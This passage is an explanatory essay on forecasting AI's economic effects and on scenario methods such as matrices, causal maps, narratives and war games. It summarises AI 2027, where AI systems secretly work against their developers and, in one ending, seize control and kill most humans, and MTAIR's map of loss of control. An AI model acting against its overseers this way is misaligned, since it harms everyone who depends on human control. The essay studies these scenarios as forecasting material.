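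Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. Among those who answered every question, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher. The median respondent expected AI to be very capable but people to use it for only two-fifths of what it can do. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 per cent thought AI would save no time on a task that suits it.

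The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model does not include rapid advances in robotics. It also leaves out business cycles, financial crises and any fall in demand when people lose their jobs, so the extreme scenario is not a worst case.

### The dispute over double-digit growth

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline.

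They are not sceptical about AI itself. They think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, so in the terms used earlier they expect fast capability without an equally fast effect on the economy. Nor do they think that economic theory rules out explosive growth. A standard textbook model can produce it, because replacing workers with machines removes labour as the bottleneck. In their view, it would take five things at once:

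- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to goods and services that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

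Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in 15 years has grown by only 4.7 per cent a year, whereas becoming ten times as rich in that time would take 16.6 per cent a year. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, doubling within 15 years takes 6.1 per cent a year for the remaining ten. This is a useful check on casual forecasts, though a startling number is not evidence against a forecast.

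The list of five conditions is persuasive partly because long lists make any outcome look improbable. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 per cent. But they aren't independent, since AI that automated research would probably also automate other work faster. The list may also be too strict. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth passes 15 per cent although AI automates only cognitive work and faster research contributes almost nothing. But their model assumes there is demand for the output, so it doesn't resolve the worry about who would buy it.

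The most concrete reply so far is a bet. EconoTimes, relying on a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, reports that the philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have bet against Moll that American GDP per person will rise by at least 15 per cent in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. They win $80,000 if it does, and Moll wins $20,000 if it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson supports Moll's side. MacAskill and Patel gain on average if the chance of such a rise is above 20 per cent, so they could accept the bet without thinking the explosion probable.

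If the growth rate that the extreme scenario reaches at the start of 2030 lasted a year, it would be just enough for them to win. But like many bets on AI, this one combines a claim about structure with a deadline, and it tests the article only loosely. Moll would still win the money if growth reached 12 per cent in 2032 or if an explosion began in 2035, though either would contradict Moll and Imas.

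More argument may not close the gap between technologists and economists. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from two centuries of steady growth will want much stronger evidence for explosive growth than someone who starts from two years of AI benchmarks.

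### Whether early means fast

Date and structure often depend on the same inputs. A stripped-down version of Davidson's model shows how. Suppose full automation needs a certain number of tenfold increases in effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The takeoff starts a fixed number of tenfold increases before that point. All these values are invented:

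| Case | Tenfold increases to full automation | Of which during takeoff | Tenfold increases per year | Takeoff starts | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 3 | 1 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Full automation is harder | 10 | 3 | 1 | Year 7 | 3 years |
| Takeoff covers a wider gap | 8 | 5 | 1 | Year 3 | 5 years |
| Progress is faster | 8 | 3 | 2 | Year 2.5 | 1.5 years |

Making full automation harder changes only the date, which fits what the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten found with the full model. A wider gap brings an earlier start and a slower takeoff, while faster progress brings an earlier start and a faster takeoff. The correlation between timing and structure therefore depends on which input the forecaster is most unsure about.

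If AI has not yet reached the start of the takeoff and full automation is only two tenfold increases away, the takeoff can't span more than two tenfold increases. Very short timelines thus tend to imply short takeoffs. An early takeoff also tends to be faster because companies can still multiply their spending on chips, while later on they may be near the limit of what investors will pay. But if the takeoff starts early, there are fewer chips in the world to run AI workers, which slows it down.

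In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, an earlier AI transition is also a faster one. AI's share of work reaches 6 per cent around September 2028 in the substantial scenario and then takes 15 or 16 months to double. In the extreme scenario, it reaches 6 per cent about eleven months earlier and doubles in nine months. Korinek and colleagues drew all the curves through the same point in 2026, so a steeper curve has to reach 6 per cent earlier and double faster. The scenarios are therefore not independent evidence that an earlier transition would be faster.

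The AI Futures Model allows more separation between when AI can automate programming and how fast AI progresses afterwards. The timing depends largely on the trend in time horizons. For example, going from 16-hour to 160-hour tasks takes about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days and 21 months if it doubles every 196 days. The speed afterwards depends more on how quickly AI's research judgement improves and how soon good ideas run out. But growth in computing power affects both, so the separation is only partial.

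A forecaster can run any of these models many times with different inputs, sort the runs by when takeoff starts, and report the length of takeoff separately for early and late starts. Reporting only the median start date and the median length hides how the two are related. If takeoff starts in 2028 and lasts one year in half the runs, and starts in 2036 and lasts seven years in the other half, a forecast of "2032, lasting four years" doesn't match any of the runs.

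### Finding the assumption that drives the result

When two forecasts differ, the quickest test is to swap their inputs one at a time. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out a case in which this works perfectly. Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024, multiplying four inputs to get the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Acemoglu's answer for ten years was 0.66 per cent, and Aghion and Bunel's was 6.8 per cent:

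| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Adjusted labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |

The four ratios multiply to about ten, which is the whole difference between the forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, where the ratios add instead of multiplying, exposure (how many tasks AI can affect) accounts for 47 per cent of the gap, profitability for 33 per cent, cost savings for 17 per cent and the labour share for 3 per cent. Two people in this dispute would do best to discuss exposure and skip the labour share.

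In a larger model the inputs interact, so the answer depends on the starting point. The next table takes the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues and changes one assumption at a time to its extreme value. It uses their equations for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs at once and AI has no effect on research, which is why the first figure is 8.9 per cent and not the published 8.3:

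| Change to the substantial scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| None | +8.9% |
| AI can affect 50% of tasks instead of 30% | +15.5% |
| People use AI for 60% of that work instead of 40% | +13.8% |
| Productivity gain of 123% instead of 57% | +11.1% |
| No new human tasks | +10.9% |
| 90% of AI use replaces a worker instead of 75% | +9.8% |
| All five changes together | +43% |

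The model multiplies capability by diffusion, so a 10 per cent rise in either has the same effect. Capability seems to matter most only because its range is proportionally wider. Going from 30 to 50 raises capability by two-thirds, while going from 40 to 60 raises diffusion by half. For a forecaster who thinks diffusion could be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent, diffusion is the larger uncertainty.

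Changing the five assumptions one at a time adds about 17 percentage points in total, but changing them together adds 34. A higher productivity gain adds about 2 points in the substantial scenario, where people use AI for 12 per cent of all work, and about 8 points when the other four assumptions are already extreme. Testing it only from the substantial scenario would therefore understate its effect. The published figure for the extreme scenario is 32 per cent, so unemployment and slow moves between occupations reduce the possible gain by about a quarter. Readers can repeat these tests with those frictions included, using the interactive tool at Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*.

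Some of the most influential assumptions don't vary between the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme case with different values for how readily investors supply more capital when returns rise. GDP in 2030 ranged from 21 to 43 per cent above the path without AI, and the average wage ranged from 9 per cent below that path to 30 per cent above it. By contrast, lowering the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 0.2 in the equations behind the table reduces the gain with all five changes only from 43 to 41 per cent. In that case, AI roughly doubles productivity where people use it, so the remaining tasks don't become a severe bottleneck while displaced workers can move to them. This elasticity, which divides economists most, would matter far more after 2030, once the gain on automated tasks was tenfold or more.

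## Building scenarios with matrices, causal maps, narratives and games

The models in the last section need a number for every assumption. Scenario planners begin with the forces behind a change and sort their effects into those already on the way and those still uncertain. Then they describe a few futures that differ on the uncertain ones, and prepare for each. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, separate from the statistical and judgemental methods that make up most forecasting.

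Pierre Wack, who led this work at Shell in the 1970s, described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). Anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict floods downstream some days later, and Wack called such effects "predetermined". In the early 1970s demand for oil was rising fast, but several big exporters already earned more than they could usefully spend at home, so they had little reason to pump more. His team made the structural forecast that the era of cheap, plentiful oil would end, but could not tell when or how. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) recount in *Polyscene* that when the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a scenario in which supply was disrupted.

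Some effects of AI are also hard to reverse. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, once people have copied it, and chips already in data centres will keep working for years. Planners disagree about whether to take further progress in AI as given too. In the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), even the lowest level of capability in 2030 is substantially above today's. By contrast, *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a new "AI winter", a slump in progress and investment.

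A good scenario in this tradition is plausible, internally consistent and relevant to a decision, and it challenges what the planners already expect. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, instead of being variations on one base case. Abdelwahed and colleagues stress that "plausible" means only that something could happen. Planners therefore often treat all the scenarios as equally plausible and give them no probabilities.

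### Two axes and four stories

To build a two-by-two matrix, planners list the forces that affect their question, pick the two that are most important and most uncertain, and give each two values. Each of the four combinations becomes the outline of a story. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' simplified version of the Shell exercise, the oil cartel either holds together or splits, and the region either goes to war or stays at peace. War and a united cartel lead to an embargo, while peace and a divided cartel lead to continued growth.

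CFG places its five AI scenarios on a chart with the speed of AI progress on one axis and the concentration of development on the other. Such a chart is appealing because a minister can remember it and check a draft law against each corner in an afternoon.

Matrices most often fail because they sort scenarios by only two variables. CFG's chart can put a world where hospitals and banks adopt AI quickly at the same point as a world where they don't. The axes may also be related. If fast progress turns small leads into large ones, it will tend to concentrate development, so few plausible scenarios will combine fast progress with many equal developers. Planners then have to invent a story for that corner. They can catch this problem early by asking what would cause the outcome in each corner, and can choose a different axis if the only answer is coincidence.

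### Listing every combination

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis, which allows more than two factors. Planners list the factors, give each a few possible values, identify pairs of values that can't occur together, and discard every combination that contains such a pair.

The Government Office for Science used this method in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Testing each outcome against every other left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

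Suppose a ministry wants scenarios for the five years after AI first does half of the research at a leading laboratory. It chooses four factors:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Capability path | Slows to less than half its present pace; keeps or exceeds its present pace |
| Feedback from AI to AI research | Weak; strong but fading; self-sustaining |
| Diffusion | Slow; fast |
| Leading developers after five years | One; two to five; more than five |

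A developer counts as leading if its best model is less than a year behind the world's best at the present pace of progress. There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The values don't include a sudden jump in capability because the evidence for one is weak, but the ministry could add it to any scenario as a shock.

| Pair struck out | Reason | Combinations removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing capability, self-sustaining feedback | Progress can't keep speeding up and slow down at once | 6 | 30 |
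| Slowing capability, one leading developer | When the leader slows, others catch up | 4 | 26 |
| Self-sustaining feedback, more than five leading developers | A lag of a few months soon amounts to years of progress | 2 | 24 |
| Weak feedback, one leading developer | The lead doesn't feed on itself, and methods spread through papers and staff | 2 | 22 |

The main benefit of writing these reasons down is that others can dispute them. The last reason is the weakest, since a government could merge its country's laboratories by decree. The first exclusion holds only if broad abilities accelerate along with the narrow ones that drive AI research. If they might not, the ministry would need another factor.

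Striking out the combination of self-sustaining feedback and slow diffusion as well would remove the futures in which AI accelerates inside laboratories and the public gets the least warning.

From the remaining 22, the ministry should choose scenarios that would make it do different things. These four use every value at least once:

| Scenario | Capability | Feedback | Diffusion | Leading developers | What the ministry would need |
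|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tools everywhere | Slows | Weak | Fast | More than five | Retraining, and defences against misuse of models that anyone can run |
| Long reorganisation | Keeps pace | Strong but fading | Slow | Two to five | Help for hospitals and schools that struggle to adopt AI |
| Hidden acceleration | Keeps pace | Self-sustaining | Slow | One | Inspectors inside the leading company, and emergency powers drafted in advance |
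| Everything at once | Keeps pace | Self-sustaining | Fast | Two to five | Income support on a large scale, and an agreement among rival developers |

This ministry doesn't need a separate scenario for a long reorganisation with more than five developers, because the extra developers would hardly change what it has to do. A cyber-security agency might need one, because more developers mean more places from which someone could steal a model.

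The method saves work on problems larger than this example, whose ten values form 37 pairs to check and 36 combinations. The 2026 edition of the UK scenarios scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

Some pairs are possible, but one outcome makes the other less likely. If only one company leads, for example, customers and governments may hesitate to depend on it, which makes fast diffusion less likely. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966, quantifies such influences. Suppose the ministry gives a single leader a 30 per cent chance, and gives fast diffusion a 40 per cent chance overall but only a 20 per cent chance if there is a single leader. The chance of fast diffusion with several leaders must then be about 49 per cent, because 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 49 is roughly 40. An estimate of 40 per cent for that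 case would contradict the other three.

Both methods typically describe how a period ends without showing how the world gets there, which can hide contradictions in the order of events. In the Shell example, a united cartel could impose an embargo and then split, leaving an embargo in force with nobody able to enforce it. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote software that builds sequences of events and checks every stage for such contradictions. They started it from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that did go to war over the next five years. But they built the model after those wars had begun, so this is weak evidence that it can forecast wars.

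### Maps of causes

A causal map shows the steps that could lead to an outcome. Planners start from the outcome, ask what could directly cause it, ask the same question about each cause, and connect the answers with arrows. They can then mark whether each cause increases or decreases its effect, and add probabilities.

The largest attempt at a causal map for advanced AI is *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, 2022). It grew out of Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The map covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how abilities might then improve (including through self-improvement or sudden jumps), what safety research could contribute, and how people might lose control. Users can enter their own probabilities in the accompanying software.

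Causal maps are most useful for locating a disagreement. Suppose two forecasters are estimating the chance that one company ends up far ahead of all others. Both give an 80 per cent chance that AI research becomes automated, and a 60 per cent chance that a self-sustaining acceleration would leave one company far ahead. They differ only on whether automation would lead to such an acceleration, which one puts at 50 per cent and the other at 10. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 24 per cent for the first forecaster and about 5 per cent for the second. They can then look for evidence about whether automation would cause the acceleration, instead of arguing about corporate competition.

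As a causal map grows, it becomes hard to read, and people rarely notice missing arrows. The usual networks for calculating probabilities can't contain feedback loops, so a planner has to draw AI this year as a cause of research next year, which is a cause of AI the year after. Repeating the boxes for each year soon turns a map of forty boxes into one of several hundred.

### Writing AI 2027 one period at a time

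A narrative puts events in order from the start. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. About 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals its leading model early in 2027. Within about a year, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence, and staff find signs that the systems are working against them. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. If the company keeps racing, AI systems control nearly everything by 2030 and kill almost all humans. If it slows down, it switches to a safer design and humanity narrowly survives.

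The authors wrote the racing ending first, then added the other from roughly the same premises. Eli Lifland, one of them, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that they wanted to show what success might require and to avoid seeming too certain of disaster. They also tried to write a slowdown that would still end well if making AI safe took more than a few months, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. Trying to write that scenario exposed a difficulty that a probability for "humanity slows down in time" could have hidden.

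Long narratives are hard to revise. The date in the story was close to Kokotajlo's median when the work began in early 2024, but his median had moved later by publication. The team could easily change its estimates of computing power, but moving the main events to 2028, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required so much rewriting that the team made few such changes. The accompanying takeoff forecast affected the spacing of the story's milestones, but it mostly explains reasoning that the story already contained.

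Readers may therefore treat the story's pace as a firmer estimate than it is. Lifland's current median estimate for the time from fully automated programming to superintelligence is two years, about twice as long as in *AI 2027*, and he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. The title also drew more attention to the date than the authors had expected.

### Why detail persuades and misleads

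Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35 per cent (0.9^10). A reader who finds each step convincing may still think the whole scenario is probable.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting congress for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year, and another group for the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second scenario is necessarily less likely, but the typical estimate for it was more than three times as high.

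The steps of a real scenario are seldom independent, and sharing a few common causes can make them more likely to all happen together. Suppose one shared cause, such as a strong feedback loop, has a 90 per cent chance of being present. Each of the ten steps has a 98 per cent chance if the cause is present and an 18 per cent chance if it isn't. Every step still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but all ten now happen 74 per cent of the time. If the shared cause is missing, though, most of the steps will probably fail.

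*AI 2027* doesn't claim that its details are likely. Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors aimed for the most plausible story at that level of detail and chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as whether AI systems become misaligned and how far the government gets involved. On other points they made themselves pick something specific, such as particular goals for the AI systems, although Lifland recalls putting the chance of exactly those goals at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that writing out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete claims let people judge years later who was right.

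Leaving out unlikely events would also make a story unrealistic. If a shocking event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely course will never include one, even though there is a 67 per cent chance of at least one within three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few surprises.

This is a good defence of writing detailed scenarios, but readers can still overrate them. Authors could help by marking the few claims the forecast depends on and labelling the rest as illustration. More scenarios by other people would help too. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that he hoped to inspire many, and his team offered prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland said in 2026 that the submissions were less exciting than the team had hoped.

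### From prediction to recommendation

In July 2026 the same organisation, AI Futures Project, published a different kind of scenario. *AI 2040* presents a plan that the team recommends, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team had explained its reasons in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), which argues that many policy proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better.

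The change in purpose required different rules for writing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that the United States makes good choices because the authors stipulate it, while every other country behaves believably and tries to block the plan when it has reason to. Lifland agreed with Filan's summary that the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* forecast government decisions and relied partly on wishful thinking about AI safety, while the new scenario does the reverse.

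A detailed narrative can expose a constraint that a general proposal for "a treaty on AI" would not reveal. In *AI 2040*, the two countries agree to move their AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. The plan therefore can't simply hold AI back for fifty years.

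However, a scenario that mixes hopes with predictions is hard to interpret. In the story, AI systems begin an intelligence explosion soon after governments hand some powers to them in 2040. Alexander writes that this timing is "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if that is how long safety takes. Someone who read only the story could easily mistake one of its most important dates for advice. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The authors also kept correcting the scenario and its supplements into September, as Timewell (2026) notes, so anyone who quotes its numbers should say which version they used.

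### Letting other people make the decisions

A single author decides how every government and company in a story behaves. In a role-play exercise, other people make those decisions, and they may do things the author would never have written.

The best-documented example for AI is *Intelligence Rising*, a game that Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox developed. Teams play governments and AI companies, and choose research and policies over several turns while facilitators work out the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In those games, races between players were destabilising, and international agreements appeared repeatedly but were hard to keep. Cyber-security often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

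*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a narrower format, RAND's "Day After" exercises, in which participants discuss a single crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. Each crisis is also a signpost, an event that would show which kind of AI future was under way. The format tests immediate responses well but leaves out the long series of earlier choices that a full game includes.

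The typical mistake is to treat game results as forecasts. If the rules reward players for reaching advanced AI first, races will be common in the games whether or not they are common in the world. Players also risk nothing when they bluff or escalate. Even if the aim is only to learn how players behave, a few dozen games can easily miss some outcomes. An outcome with a one-in-ten chance in each game would fail to appear in 25 games about 7 per cent of the time.

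Games are more reliable for discovering possible moves than for estimating how often people will make them. Running the same game with different people, such as military officers, company staff and trade unionists, is a useful check on the results. The AI Futures Project makes this easier by offering its exercise to other groups. If every group ends in a race, the rules may be the cause, but if only the officers do, the players matter more.

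### What official scenarios vary

Governments and research institutes have published several sets of AI scenarios. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did so in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), and RAND has explored eight possible results of AGI for world politics. The sets differ in which features of the transition they allow to change:

| Set | Scenarios | What varies |
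|---|---|---|
| OECD | 4 | Progress in capability, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates |
| Government Office for Science | 5 | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation |
| RAND | 8 | How centralised AGI development is, and whether the outcome favours the United States |
| CFG | 5 | Speed of progress, and concentration of development |

The OECD's scenarios help someone who needs to know what AI might be able to do, but a planner has to add assumptions about how widely people will use it. RAND's set is harder to use as a forecast of structure because a favourable outcome for the United States is a result, not a cause, so the report relies on additional assumptions to explain how each result comes about.

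The UK set is the most useful of the four for a planner interested in how the parts of a transition combine, because it includes scenarios that a forecast of capability alone would not distinguish. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows after 2028. In "Slow Burn", firms give AI little autonomy and its economic effects are small. In "Open Frontier", cheap open-weight models spread widely, many workers lose their jobs, and defences against misuse fall behind.

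The Government Office for Science made adoption and job losses separate factors only in the 2026 edition, after reviewers commented on the earlier set. The Office still generally assumes that greater capability leads to greater adoption. It acknowledges that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could stop adoption from rising with capability, but none of its five scenarios combines very capable AI with little use of it. A department using the set should add a sixth scenario that does, because economic statistics would mislead a government most in that situation.

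Neither the UK scenarios nor CFG's treat AI speeding up AI research as a separate factor. The UK scenarios include it in capability. This requires one fewer axis, but planners can't tell whether fast progress depends mainly on more chips, so they can't tell how much limiting chip sales would slow that progress.

Similarities between the sets are weak evidence that the scenarios are right, because one group may have taken a shared assumption from another. CFG consulted other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while writing its own.

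### When society answers back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks many scenarios portray people as too passive. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. He objects that in these accounts feedback always makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

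Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People may organise for or against AI, and countries may adopt it at different speeds. Some users may become attached to AI systems, while others resist because they feel AI is being forced on them. Beliefs can also have effects whether or not they are true, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore expects the anticipation of powerful AI to disrupt society before the technology itself does, and calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

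An example with invented numbers shows how much a reaction can matter. Suppose AI does 5 per cent of all work and its share grows by half each year. After four years, it does 25 per cent. Now suppose that each percentage point of work AI does provokes enough strikes, lawsuits and new rules to cut that growth rate by two percentage points. After four years, AI does less than 16 per cent of the work, and its share never passes 25 per cent. Nobody knows how strong the real reaction would be, and Jedlička offers no estimate, so he shows that scenarios leave out possible paths but not that those paths are likely.

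The criticism applies less to *AI 2027*. In that story, an employee leaks a warning to the press, the government takes a growing role, and a vote decides the ending. The role-play exercises also gave the authors some idea of how other people might respond. But a small group of officials and executives makes the decisive choices, and the wider public has much less influence.

In "Slow Burn", one of the UK scenarios, populist parties campaign against AI, and employers hold back partly for that reason. The Government Office for Science deliberately leaves out any response by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. That is sensible for testing policy, but it makes "Take-Off" unsuitable as a forecast for Britain, since a government would be unlikely to do nothing in response to such events.

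Planners can correct for this with the methods they already use. On a causal map, they can look for arrows that slow a process down, such as one from job losses to restrictions on AI. In a narrative, they can stop after each period and ask who has lost something and what those people will do next. They should also ask how publishing the scenario might change events. A widely read account of an AI race could frighten governments into cooperating, or convince each government that the others are already racing.

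### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Most of the evidence that scenario planning helps consists of stories from companies that used it, especially Shell. Shell was better prepared than its rivals for the 1973 oil crisis, but it is one company, and nobody knows how it would have done without its scenarios. Companies whose scenarios were useless also have less reason to write about them.

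Experiments on scenario planning have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf report that it made management students less prone to framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are worded differently. But Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that imagining many possible futures could make experts' probabilities worse. They gave so much weight to each story that their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. Abdelwahed and colleagues also describe the evidence on bias as mixed. Scenarios may well broaden the range of outcomes people consider while making them worse at judging how likely each one is.

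Good scenarios don't help if managers ignore them. When a team under Arie de Geus reviewed Shell's use of scenarios in the early 1980s, it blamed poor results mainly on how managers made decisions afterwards. British departments have used the government's AI scenarios widely, but that doesn't show that policies improved. The government could test this by giving the scenarios to a random half of the teams working on AI policy. Independent reviewers who didn't know which teams had received them could then compare how well each team's plans coped with a surprise.

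## Attaching probabilities and checking the forecast against events

Scenario planners often leave out probabilities, but a ministry with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario. For that it needs the chance of each scenario and the outcome it expects if that scenario comes true. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives an overall forecast:

overall forecast = sum of (probability of each scenario × outcome expected in it)

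The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

Two forecasters can agree on expected economic growth but disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is and how much growth it would bring. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, and expects the economy to grow by 10 per cent a year if it comes and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 40 per cent chance, and expects growth of 4 per cent if it comes and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Both forecast 2.8 per cent overall. Benchmark trends and the strength of the feedback loop could help settle their disagreement about the probability. Benchmark scores won't settle their disagreement about growth, because it is about diffusion and bottlenecks.

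### A survey that asks for both halves

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to collect both halves from the same people, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Several of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

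Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, then forecast the American economy under each. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now, whether or not anyone used it. These are the economists' answers:

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by the end of 2030 | Average probability | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
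|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; taxis that drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.6% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Better work than any freelance programmer or paralegal; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% | 55.0% |
| Overall forecast | | | 2.5% | 58.3% |

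The growth and participation figures are medians. The 57.0 per cent comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 per cent in January 2025. Economists expect it to be 61.5 per cent at the start of 2030 if AI progress is slow and about 59 per cent if it is rapid.

Weighting the economists' growth forecast for each scenario by its probability gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5 per cent, the same as their overall forecast. The same calculation for participation gives 57.6 per cent, slightly below their overall forecast of 58.3. A small mismatch is not a concern, because medians from a group needn't combine exactly.

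Superforecasters gave slow progress a 45.0 per cent chance and rapid progress 12.6 per cent. The public gave 40.8 and 18.1 per cent. Every group thought rapid progress the least likely of the three, but the groups differed on how much it would matter by mid-century:

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall forecast | Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid progress | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
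|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

These later figures are a better guide to what respondents think very capable AI would do. The earlier growth figures cover the five years to the end of 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so even in the rapid scenario much of those five years passes before the most capable systems exist.

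Every group's median forecast is far below the explosive growth that some AI researchers expect. Economists said they were cautious mainly because they expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as electrification, cars and personal computers did. They were also much less certain about the rapid scenario, where their median 80 per cent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 per cent. Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical data shown in the survey may have drawn people's answers towards the past.

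Participation falls even in the slow scenario, as the population ages. In the rapid scenario, it falls a further 4.2 percentage points by 2050, which Karger and colleagues translate into roughly 10 million lost jobs. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

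Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and the economy mostly disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for about 84 per cent, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16.1 per cent, and disagreement about which scenario will happen for only 0.3 per cent. For participation in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement account for 39.7 and 0.2 per cent respectively.

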